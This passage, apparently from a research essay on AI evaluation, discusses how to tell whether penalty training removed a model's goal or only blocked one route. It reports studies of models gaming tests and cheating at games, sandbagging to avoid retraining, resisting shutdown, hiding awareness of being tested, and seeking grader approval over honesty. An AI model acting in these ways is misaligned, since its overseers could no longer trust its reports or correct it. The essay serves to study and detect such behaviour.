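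Expressing effects as odds ratios helps when comparing a trained model with a control that misbehaves far more often. The odds of an event with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p). In an invented example, raising the stakes increases the control model's cheating from 30% to 50%, so its odds rise from 0.43 to 1, a ratio of 2.3. The penalized model's cheating rises from 1% to 2.3%, a much smaller increase in percentage points but the same odds ratio. The penalty has made cheating rare without making the model less sensitive to the stakes. The tester would need about 1,500 runs at each level of stakes to have a good chance of detecting such a small change, and the odds ratio is undefined for a model that never cheats.

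Selection during trial runs can distort carry-over, and it can also make the stakes seem to affect behavior when they don't. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a researcher who adjusts a scenario containing a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehavior. Some drop is likely even if the threat doesn't motivate the model, because the researcher chose the adjustments that produced misbehavior with the threat present. They reduced this problem by trying each adjustment on randomly chosen combinations of features and on randomly chosen models.

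### When the model avoids the means

Suppose a model interferes with shutdown procedures less often after a change in its training. Järviniemi and colleagues say that it may care less about its own survival, or it may have become less willing to interfere with any process people have set up. These explanations predict different behavior when a threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown procedure. The researchers suggest measuring how much more often the model interferes when doing so can change the outcome than when it can't.

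Another check is to ask the model to use the same means for a permitted purpose. The user could tell the coding agent that one expected answer is wrong and ask it to correct the file. If the penalized agent refuses and the control agent complies, the penalty has taught the penalized agent to avoid the file. In that case, if it also leaves the file alone in the main test, that is weak evidence about its goal.

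ExploitGym has this check built in, because the assigned task is itself an attack. Astra did attack the assigned targets, so a general reluctance to hack can't explain why it ignored the planted flags. It could still have learned a narrower rule, such as attacking only the targets named in the task. OpenAI would welcome that rule, but the rule wouldn't stop a model from taking unearned credit when it can do so without attacking anything.

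If the coding agent corrects the test file when asked, it may likewise have learned only to leave test files alone unless somebody asks. The tester then needs a route that doesn't involve a forbidden file, such as writing known answers into the program. Writing the program is the agent's job, so a rule about which files it may edit wouldn't block this route.

Astra's restraint seems uneven, because it still sometimes looks for another route when a different kind of obstacle blocks it. In a test that OpenAI built after Astra's training had ended, the model runs into a barrier such as an access-denied error while doing office work. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and getting past a barrier to finish an assigned task is a different outcome from claiming an unearned flag.

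### Why an unfamiliar opportunity looks like a test

A new route can look like a trap, and a model that has learned to expect traps may ignore it for that reason alone. Real work seldom offers a clear choice between failing and cheating, so a planted flag that comes within reach just as the honest task proves impossible looks suspicious. A route unlike anything in training can also look odd.

The other controls can make this worse. Pointing out the answer file rules out inattention but draws attention to the trap, and higher stakes make the scenario more dramatic. Järviniemi and colleagues studied what led Claude 4.5 models to mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test. As they had expected, a conflict between the model's goals and people's raised the odds, but they were surprised that conflicts and threats changed the odds by at most a factor of two. Smaller details, such as whether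 a person would review the model's actions, mattered about as much.

Suspicion of being tested is a serious concern with Astra. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, found that Astra mentioned being in a test much more often than Sol did. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

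### How often models notice, and how often they mention it

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by having a second model read the first model's reasoning and flag any remark about a possible test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier simulated audits in which some models voiced suspicion 17% to 21% of the time. The paper treats such counts as a lower bound, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Asking a model directly whether it is in a test or real use gives something closer to an upper bound, according to the paper, because the question prompts the model to look for clues.

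The two measures can move in opposite directions. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two Claude models:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being in a test, unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test when asked afterward | 12.5% | 45.5% |

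A tester who counted only remarks would conclude that the newer model notices tests less often. The evidence from more recent Claude models is inconclusive. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes awareness of being tested as significant and "not always verbalized", while in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 it reports significantly more remarks about testing than in earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that measurements of the model's internal activity indicated awareness in about 29% of audit scenarios.

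In open models too, internal measurements of test awareness often disagree with what the model says. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on six open models. At its best layer, the probe distinguished test questions from ordinary conversation in every model, with an AUC above 0.7. But a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the correlation between the two measures on individual prompts never reached 0.19. The probe may be responding to the topic or layout of test questions rather than to any suspicion. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) reports that smaller models detect tests by the prompt's format, while larger ones often reason about the situation. If this holds for the most capable models, changing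 the layout of a planted opportunity will do little to hide the test when the opportunity itself is implausible.

### Why unspoken awareness is hard to exclude

Researchers can't check a detector of unspoken evaluation awareness on an ordinary model, because they don't know which prompts made the model suspicious. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the sign § to an answer whenever it believes someone is evaluating it. They did this with about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that behave this way. Further training removed most talk of evaluations from the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers.

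How often the sign appeared depended strongly on the prompt. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers when the prompt only identified the model as a member of that family, in 94.3% when the prompt added that this was an evaluation, and in none when the prompt added that this wasn't one.

The experimenters then tried to use the model's activations to predict whether it would go on to write the sign. The best of ten linear probes had a median AUC of 0.66 over four sets of prompts. A method that translates activations into likely words reached 0.72, and a model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.63. Guessing gives 0.5, and each method did no better than guessing on at least one set.

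These methods failed even though the model relied on conspicuous clues, which should have made the case easy. It responded mostly to questions that looked like exam questions and much less to hints that a request had a hidden purpose. In scenarios from the original blackmail study, the sign appeared in fewer than 1% of answers, even when the prompt stated that the model was in an evaluation. An agent suspecting that a planted answer file is a trap is closer to those scenarios, for which this model provides almost no examples to learn from.

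### Does suspicion change what models do?

Awareness matters to a novel-opportunity test only if it affects whether the model takes the route, and the evidence on this is mixed. Researchers can investigate this by steering the model, which means adding a pattern to its activations, or removing one, while it writes. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B toward awareness lowered its self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9%. Steering it away from awareness left the score almost unchanged, but there may have been little awareness to remove, since words associated with it appeared in only 0.8% of the unsteered model's output.

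Anthropic tried suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested. This modestly increased some misbehavior, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model might behave worse when it thinks it isn't being tested. But Anthropic also suggests that reasoning about whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes harmful requests, and that it would reason the same way in real use. Anthropic again found only modest effects on behavior in the later Opus 4.8.

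Singh and Chaudhary got a much larger effect by both cleaning up the prompt and steering the activations, which changed their models' behavior on about 71% of 200 prompts. However, their largest models have little more than ten billion parameters, they chose prompts on which the models showed high awareness, and rewording a prompt can change an answer for other reasons. In the anti-scheming tests described earlier, awareness also affected covert actions.

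None of these experiments measured how much suspicion would reduce the use of a held-out route. A tester could do so by offering the same route with more or fewer signs of a test and comparing the trained model with its control at each level. If the trained model takes the route more often as the signs disappear, while the control's rate hardly changes, part of the apparent carry-over came from suspicion. If the trained model declines throughout, it may have lost the goal or recognized every version as a test.

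### More realistic tests

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make it harder for models to recognize audits run with the simulation tool Petri. In their main method, the auditing model drafts several versions of each step, revises them using criticism from a copy of the tested model, and continues with the version that the copy rates most like real use. They then showed the tested model a finished audit next to a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit half the time.

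| Model under test | Audits judged more realistic, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

In coding scenarios, running the model inside the software that developers use raised Sonnet 4.6's figure from 9% to 21%, but the other models stayed at 3% or below. Combining the methods worked better than either alone. All these figures are far below 50%, although choosing between two transcripts is probably easier than becoming suspicious during a task.

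After the audits became more realistic, ratings of misbehavior rose for three of the models and fell for GPT-5.5. Neither change shows the effect of awareness alone, because the situations had changed too. Much of GPT-5.5's original rating came from drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator after discovering wrongdoing that nobody would address, and the realistic audits no longer put it in that position. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harm that was part of routine work, though it had refused the same harm when the audit made it obvious. Testers who make a held-out route more realistic therefore need to confirm that the revised scenario still contains the route, and to measure the control model again.

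Starting from real tasks avoids some of this problem. OpenAI simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and compared it with Sol's. On matched tasks, Astra was flagged about 53% less often for the more serious kinds of misbehavior, whereas the planted flags had suggested that the same kind of misbehavior had disappeared altogether. We would expect this difference if Astra behaves better when it suspects a test. But the simulation mostly caught overeager engineering, such as using privileged access without clear approval, and training may have reduced that less. The true reduction may also be smaller than 53%, because the flagging depended on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there.

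### Matching controls to explanations

Testers can start by explicitly asking the model to use a route, in separate runs, because this quickly shows which routes it can use at all. Comparing runs with more and fewer signs of a test works best at the end, after testers have used the other controls to find out how visible the route must be and how much the outcome must be worth.

| Why the model ignored the route | Control | What remains uncertain |
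|---|---|---|
| It can't find the route or make it work | Ask it outright to use the route, in several ways | If it fails, whether it is unable or refusing |
| It doesn't notice the route | Mention the route without giving permission; check the record of what the model opened | Whether it understood what the route offered; whether the mention made it suspicious |
| The outcome is worth too little | Offer the same route with the outcome worth more, nothing or less than nothing | Whether it believed the stakes; whether it wants something the tester didn't vary |
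| It avoids the means | Offer a permitted use of the same means, and a route to the outcome by different means | Whether it avoids a narrower class of actions, such as unauthorized ones |
| It suspects a test | Offer the same route with more and fewer signs of a test; measure awareness both from remarks and by asking | Whether it recognized every version as a test without mentioning it |

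## Why might a model take a new route without the old goal?

Taking a held-out route is stronger evidence about a model's goals than ignoring one, but it can also mislead. Suppose the coding agent is penalized for overwriting run_tests() and then edits the file of expected answers. It may still want a fake pass, or it may have one of the other reasons in the table. To check each reason, the tester can change the setup so that an agent that wants a fake pass should behave differently from one acting for that reason.

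| Other reason for the edit | Change the tester makes | If this is the reason | If the agent wants a fake pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions seem to allow it | State that the expected answers are right and that only a correct program is useful | Stops editing | Still edits |
| It mistakes the answers for outdated ones | Tell it that the grader uses a separate copy of the file | Still edits | Has no reason to edit |
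| It plays a part that the scenario suggests | Remove the cue, such as a note from an earlier agent that cheated | Stops editing | Still edits |
| It imitates text in which agents take such chances | Keep the familiar setup, but warn that any edit makes the tests fail | Still edits | Has no reason to edit |
| The edit serves another aim, such as saving work | Let it stop early and report failure at no cost | Stops early | Still edits |
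| The penalty training created a new tendency | Offer the same file to the model saved before the penalty | The saved model leaves the file alone | The saved model edits it too |

### Why three models cheat at games

In *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models*, Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026) investigated why GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro cheat at games. They did not train the models, so the experiment has no penalized route or before-and-after comparison. But a tester could use their methods to investigate why a model took a held-out route.

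In one game, the model played tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board, with four in a row to win, against a program that played perfectly. A win added 10 points, and a draw or a loss subtracted 1. The model could buy the best next move as a hint, for a fee that the experimenters varied. It could also cheat, for example by editing the file that stored the board or by running the hint program directly to avoid the fee. The model first read the game's code, where it could notice these exploits, and lost a practice game, which showed it how strong the opponent was. The other game was chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program.

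The experimenters ran each model 20 times at each price and recorded which it did first, buy a hint or try to cheat. As hints became more expensive, all three models bought fewer and cheated more. At a price of 11 points, where winning with one hint scores no better than losing, they almost never bought one. In both games, GPT-5 was the most likely to buy hints and Gemini 3 Pro was the most likely to cheat.

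A model that cared only about points would never spend them on a hint, because it could cheat without losing any. Kroiz and colleagues suggest that the models may weigh points against a reluctance to cheat, but they do not claim to know why the models choose as they do. The hint purchases also count against the simplest version of the permission explanation, since a model sure that cheating was allowed would have no reason to spend points on a hint.

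Three weaker models, o3-mini and two sizes of GPT-OSS, often took hints even when they had to give up 11 points for one. If testers vary the stakes for models like these, they might see no change in behavior even if the models want a high score.

When models could not buy a hint in tic-tac-toe, each one cheated either almost always or almost never, and the experiment could not show whether a model preferred cheating or merely preferred it to losing. A test should therefore let the model choose among the held-out route, an honest option with some drawback, and failure.

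### Rerunning a model from the middle of a task

To find out which steps led to cheating, Kroiz and colleagues reran the models from different points in a run. For each action,

effect of the action = average result when restarting just after it − average result when restarting just before it

The method measures the share of runs that end in a hint rather than in cheating. It doesn't require access to a model's weights, so it works on models that outsiders can use only through a company's servers.

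They did this for four o3 runs, with 20 restarts at each point. The most influential step was o3's choice between trying to read the opponent's code and going straight to the practice game. Trying to read the code made cheating more likely. It can't have done so by revealing an exploit, because the experimenters had made the code unreadable and o3 got only an error message. They don't know why the attempt mattered, but a wish to maximize its score may have led o3 both to try to read the code and to cheat.

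They found no such pattern in GPT-5. In one run, the decisive step seemed to be importing the hint program to avoid the fee, but GPT-5 didn't repeat this in any of 20 restarts. A tester who sees a model take a held-out route once should likewise restart the run from just before that step, to learn whether the model usually takes that route or took it by chance.

GPT-5's reasoning also shows how it might have excused the cheating. In 200 restarts from a point just after it had lost the practice game, it cheated 43 times. The experimenters examined summaries from ten of those runs in which it had raised ethical concerns. It often noted that the instructions did not forbid the exploit, and sometimes suggested that finding the exploit was the real puzzle. The experimenters detected no difference in how often it cheated between runs with and without such concerns, but all the restarts came from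 a single point in one run, and there were too few to rule out a moderate effect.

The practice game affected behavior too. After GPT-5 and o3 won it against a weak opponent, they cheated less and bought fewer hints in the official game. Just telling o3 that it had won or lost made little difference. So if a tester adds a sentence to the prompt and sees no change, the explanation could still be right, because the sentence may not have convinced the model.

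Kroiz and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The project lasted two weeks and covered two games, the companies showed only summaries of the models' reasoning, and the point system may have made the models behave unusually. The researchers make causal claims about actions and how hard the game seemed, but not about motives.

### When instructions seem to permit or request the route

Singh and Kroiz also led *Why did my model do that?* (2026), a set of case studies on distinguishing between a model's possible motives. In one, DeepSeek R1 took an arithmetic test after reading a document saying that any model scoring above 50% would be retrained to lose the skill instead of being deployed. R1 scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, although it could answer nearly every question. Its reasoning suggested that it had taken the document as an instruction to do badly, even though the low scores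 looked like self-preservation.

The researchers removed the sentence about deciding whether the model could be deployed. They also made the document longer and moved the consequences to a log of past changes, with a note that the rule still applied but models were not meant to see it. R1's rate of low scores fell to 4.2%, and o3's fell from 31.6% to zero. The researchers are less confident about o3 because they could not read its full reasoning.

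This change removes the apparent instruction and keeps the threat. It distinguishes the two explanations better than an order to do well would, because a model that wanted to avoid retraining might obey a clear order anyway. However, the threat may be easier to overlook in its new place.

Changing who is affected can reveal whether a model treats an exploit as part of a puzzle. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated in puzzle-like tasks and that instructions did little to stop it. Most of the cheating disappeared when the opponent was a human. Winning was worth just as much against a human, so a goal of winning can't fully explain the cheating.

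### Mistakes, roles and familiar text

Repeated hacking doesn't rule out a mistake, because a model that has misunderstood the rules will repeat its error. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* argues that chance is an unlikely explanation when a model that has hacked once almost always hacks again in the same run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, distinguish systematic errors from inconsistent ones, and R1's low scores show that a systematic error can come from misreading the task.

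Making the honest task easier is a better check. In another case study from *Why did my model do that?*, Kimi K2 Thinking had to guess a secret number using "higher" or "lower" hints that were wrong 30% of the time. It could also read the number from a file, and did so in 76.8% of runs. When the hints were always right, the rate fell to 8.1%. If Kimi had just thought that reading the file was part of the task, the rate should have been about the same in both versions.

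A model may also take a route because somebody in the scenario has already taken it. R1 found a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted making a test too easy, so that nobody could accurately assess models for use in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 said no in 46.9% of runs, compared with 7.4% when the note attributed the tampering to a whistleblowing developer. The reason for the tampering was the same in both notes, so opposition to weapons doesn't explain the difference. R1 seems to have been staying consistent with what the note presented as its own earlier conduct.

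*Extending performative misalignment* discusses a more general form of role-playing, in which a model acts out the misbehavior it thinks the tester expects. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites cases in which Gemini models recognized what a test was looking for and deliberately did it. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model take a held-out route more often as well as less often. Removing the signs of a test should make the model take the route less often if it was performing for the tester, and more often if it was hiding a goal.

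Even without playing a role, a model that falls back on pretraining may continue a situation the way similar texts usually do. Kimi K2.5, a newer model, read the secret number in only 6 of 99 runs. When the researchers restarted it from the opening paragraph of one of those six, it cheated in 25 of 29 runs. The paragraph went over the task and its restrictions but did not mention the file. If a few opening sentences can change the rate this much, one run is poor evidence of a stable goal. But this doesn't prove imitation, because thinking about the restrictions may have made Kimi more likely to look for a way around them.

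When several reasons contribute to a behavior, removing one may have no visible effect. Researchers asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email for a company in Myanmar whose product was used to monitor ethnic minorities. In 65% of runs, it warned the investors. Changing the company's location to Sweden lowered the rate only to 59%. After the researchers removed several other reasons for concern, the same change cut the rate from 19% to 3%. Testers should therefore combine the changes in the table before they reject an explanation.

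### Other aims, including a high score

A model might take a new route to serve a goal the tester never considered. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a task in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to save a small change to a code library, but an automatic check blocked the change because of many existing errors. In 13% of runs, Kimi got around the check without fixing all the errors. This rate fell smoothly as the experimenters reduced the number of errors, which suggests that Kimi was avoiding work. *Model Incrimination* (2026), the research paper on these cases, also concludes that Kimi prefers options that take less effort.

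More worryingly, the model may pursue a high score in general. The o3 checkpoints in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* increasingly followed a hint about the grading over a direct instruction. The late checkpoint sometimes did so even when the prompt said that this would be misaligned and that the developers didn't want it, so unclear permission can't fully explain the behavior. It even followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read, after decoding it by reasoning alone, so this was not an accident.

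If a coding agent with this tendency edited the answer file, a tester who defined the outcome as a fake pass might report that the old goal survived. Stopping test results from affecting the score would help reveal the broader aim.

Such a tendency can also grow during training, as it did in o3 under every wording of the instructions tested. Training that penalizes one exploit usually also rewards a high score, so it could remove the exploit while strengthening the model's pursuit of score. The model would then have a new or stronger tendency, much like the exploits that models learn while others are penalized.

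### When the penalized aim was only a means

Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of math problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigated why. In its version of the experiment, the model requested problems one at a time and learned partway through that requesting the next one would shut down the machine before the model could submit its answers.

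| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Requested the next problem at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown if one was announced | 84% |
| That allowing shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and that it would be wiped and replaced | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs, and even an attempt to save the answers before shutting down counted as a failure to comply. When the shutdown order came after the answers had been submitted, the model always complied, even under the original instructions. Avoiding shutdown therefore seems to have been a means of finishing the task.

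Palisade's results are more mixed. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that clearer instructions reduced resistance in OpenAI's models but did not end it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, with more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, also found that the instruction's wording and position mattered. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its setup and found them less effective than the prompts it had written itself. It accepts that a mild preference for self-preservation could remain, but considers this setup too sensitive to wording to measure one.

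Neither group trained a model to stop resisting. A developer who did might penalize Gemini for disabling the shutdown script and define the penalized outcome as "the machine keeps running after an order to shut down". If the trained model then submits its answers early and lets the machine shut down, it still has the goal of finishing the task but no longer pursues the penalized outcome. This doesn't show that the old goal survived, because the developer never penalized finishing the task and probably wants the model to keep that goal.

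If the model instead leaves the script alone but prevents the shutdown in some other way, the penalty has only blocked a route. Saying that the goal survived is then correct in the sense used here, but it suggests a general wish to stay on. It would be more accurate to report that the model still resists shutdown when shutdown would keep it from finishing a task. To check this, the tester can order the shutdown after the work is done, or have another agent finish the work.

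A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that this kind of resistance is what people should worry about. Avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task, the commenter reasoned, so a capable model could keep rediscovering reasons to resist, and developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful method. Another replied that a wish to finish this particular task is enough to explain the results, so they are no longer evidence of a general drive to survive. The two commenters can both be right, because a model doesn't need to value its survival to resist shutdown repeatedly. Penalizing one kind of resistance leaves the model's reason for resisting in place.

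The broader aim is harder to identify in the o3 experiment. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment*, one of the researchers said nobody could tell whether the late checkpoint wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. A commenter thought a model with a hidden long-term plan would be unlikely to reveal itself in such a simple test. The researcher replied that the model had not yet been trained to appear well behaved, so it had little reason to expect any downside to pursuing the reward. A tester can hold out other ways of getting reward, but if reward is only a means, nobody yet knows what outcome the other held-out routes should lead to.

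## Which other tests can check the result?

A model can ignore a new route and still have the goal, or take the route for some other reason. Testing more routes with better controls reduces this uncertainty, but some other tests don't need a new route. A tester can change what the model believes is rewarded, train the model further to see how quickly the old behavior returns, or compare the model's internal activity before and after the penalty.

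### Changing what the model believes is rewarded

A model that seeks its grader's approval should behave differently once it learns that the grader rewards something else. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research measured this by giving two copies of an o3 checkpoint opposite accounts of whether the grader rewards honesty. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

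The experimenters instilled beliefs about the grader's preference by fine-tuning the model on about 4,600 invented memos, news articles and textbooks for each belief. Stating the preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or take it for a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote its code the way users preferred. The invented documents describe what somebody rewards but never show an AI acting on it, because the model might simply imitate that AI. Marks and colleagues had planted beliefs about reward models in much the same way.

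A single new belief would leave the result ambiguous. Suppose a model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, to ordinary loops, and starts writing comprehensions. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and switched to comprehensions. The experimenters dealt with this by teaching each copy two opposed preferences. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers feature f and a rival party prefers its opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two. Then

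grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the rival prefers f)

In an invented example, the copy that believes the grader likes comprehensions uses them in 70% of its programs, and the copy that believes users like them uses them in 40%. The score is the difference, 30 percentage points, which means the model follows the grader's preferences more than users'. A model that ignored both sets of preferences would score about 0, and one that followed users' preferences more would score below 0.

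Rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move, so when averaging, Højmark and colleagues use the difference in log-odds. The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). In the example, the difference is 0.85 − (−0.41), or about 1.25.

### What happened to o3

The experimenters applied the method to four checkpoints from the o3 training run. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three harmless choices of coding style, six pairings of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law) and two directions of conflict. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to whatever they had read. The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a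 task that involved keeping a promise. On two other evaluations, it was smaller and depended on which party opposed the grader.

In the honesty tests, each copy had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping its promise not to use a tool the task required.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
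|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two late copies came from the same checkpoint, but one broke its promise 9% of the time and the other almost 90% of the time. A tester who saw only the first might conclude that it had nearly lost the tendency. The pattern was similar on a second task, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

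The individual rates are less trustworthy than the gaps between them, because both early copies broke the promise much less often than the early checkpoint did before it read any documents. The experimenters suspect that reading so much text about honesty made honesty more salient to the model, whichever party was said to favor it.

### Checking the method on models with known aims

Højmark and colleagues checked whether the gap measures what it is supposed to by testing two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. The training had rewarded programs for passing unit tests, and both models had learned to edit the test files. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that hacked. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points for the ordinary model and 15 for the version that hacked. Redwood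 had independently formed the impression that the training had affected the Kimi model less. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than that one exploit.

The experimenters also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party. The versions trained to please the grader and OpenAI's leadership each favored the intended party on all four evaluations. The version trained to please users favored them on the short Python problems but leaned slightly toward the grader on the other three evaluations. The original model had also leaned toward the grader, and training had moved it toward users. The method therefore detected the change correctly but misidentified the favored party, which is a reason to compare a model's gap with its own gap before training instead of reading it alone.

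### A parallel from animal experiments

Psychologists have faced a similar problem with rats that press levers for food. A rat may press because it wants the food, or because pressing has become a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes the difference as whether the animal acts with the goal in memory. Watching the rat press doesn't reveal which is true, so experimenters change the value of the food. Adams and Dickinson's 1981 work made this test, called outcome devaluation, standard.

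*Investigating habits*, a review of the methods, describes an early version. An animal learns to press a lever for food, and then the experimenters pair the food with a drug that causes nausea. When the animal returns to the lever, it gets no food, so it can't learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. (Testers freeze a model's weights for the same reason.) Animals with moderate training press less, which suggests they had been pressing for the food. An animal acting from habit should keep pressing as much as before.

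Gentler versions temporarily change how much the animal wants the food. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice ate their fill of the flavor they had been earning or, on another day, a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the earned flavor.

Unlike devaluation, the belief experiment changes which behavior earns the reward but not how much the reward is worth. The closer equivalent of devaluation for the coding agent is to make a fake pass worthless and see whether the agent still produces one, as in the tests with varied stakes. If it keeps forging passes, it is probably acting out of habit.

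### Changing a penalized model's beliefs

A tester could penalize a model and then change its beliefs, which Højmark and colleagues did not do. The tester could use two copies of the coding agent that no longer overwrites run_tests(). One copy would read that the grader rewards a pass however the agent gets it, while the company's leadership wants honest failure reports. The other would read the reverse. The tester would then give both copies a workspace with an editable answer file.

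If the agent never edited the file before this training, but now edits it in 40% of attempts in the first copy and 1% in the second, the penalty would have taught the agent what to expect from its grader and left its interest in the grader's approval intact. Højmark and colleagues cite some early support for this worry about training against misbehavior from the anti-scheming experiments, where the training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

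If neither copy edits the file, the result is harder to interpret. The experimenters had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and even then models often failed to recall the new beliefs in some environments. They warn that on an unfamiliar model, a gap of zero could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the setup was poor. The tester should at least confirm that the agent remembers what it read, by asking it directly and by checking its reasoning during the task.

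A zero gap is also weak evidence about goals that don't involve the grader. Both copies of an agent that wants to finish its task, like the Gemini model that resisted shutdown, might break a promise equally often. To detect such a goal, the tester would have to change the model's beliefs about what leads to a finished task. In a discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* on the online forum LessWrong, one of the researchers expected the method to work for other tendencies, such as sycophancy or secret loyalties, but said they had barely explored this. A commenter wondered whether the method works only because models have not yet learned to distrust this kind of document.

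The fine-tuning itself can also complicate the result, because each copy trains on about 20 million tokens, and unrelated training can undo a learned behavior or bring one back. If both copies of the penalized agent start editing the answer file, training on the documents may have worn away the penalty's effect regardless of what they said. A third copy trained on the same number of documents about another topic would show whether this happened.

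### How quickly the behavior returns

Another way to check a penalty's effect is to train the model further and see whether the old behavior comes back. He and colleagues used this as one of their main measurements in the experiment on planted hints.

They compared several ways of stopping the cheating. One was fine-tuning on honest solutions to 1,000 questions with misleading hints, and another was reinforcement learning that rewarded the right answer and penalized the planted one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, once a model mostly answers honestly, it produces few cheating responses, so it gets little practice at abandoning one halfway through. Their own method, PEARL, addresses this by collecting responses in which the original cheating model followed the hint and cutting each off at a random point. The model in training has to continue from there, and it is rewarded if it recovers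 and reaches the right answer.

The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B switched from a right answer to the planted one. The next two columns show the rate after He and colleagues retrained the repaired models on the examples that had originally taught cheating. The last column shows the rate after retraining on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples.

| Training against cheating | Right afterward | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After unrelated training |
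|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on honest solutions | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

The cheating model started at 70.3%, so all three methods look successful in the first column. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then lost about half of that improvement after 2,000 examples. PEARL kept more of its improvement on this model, but on Qwen3-4B, plain fine-tuning kept more than PEARL did at 2,000 examples.

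He and colleagues also studied a model whose bad behavior had no specific trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to ordinary questions. When a user said "Hey, I feel bored", for example, it suggested taking expired medications. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad training leads to general bad behavior. The model gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time. The researchers had no hint or other cue to train against, so for the repair they used 500 examples of safe, helpful advice written by Claude Opus 4.6. They then retrained the repaired models on the insecure code.

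| GPT-OSS-20B | Misaligned answers before retraining | After 2,000 insecure-code examples | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Repaired by fine-tuning on safe advice | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Repaired by reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Repaired by PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The last two repairs began with a short round of fine-tuning on the safe advice. PEARL also generates more responses per question than ordinary reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed the initial fine-tuning and had both methods generate the same number of responses, PEARL still ended lower after 18,000 examples, at 0.12% compared with 1.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

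### Why a fast return may not show a goal

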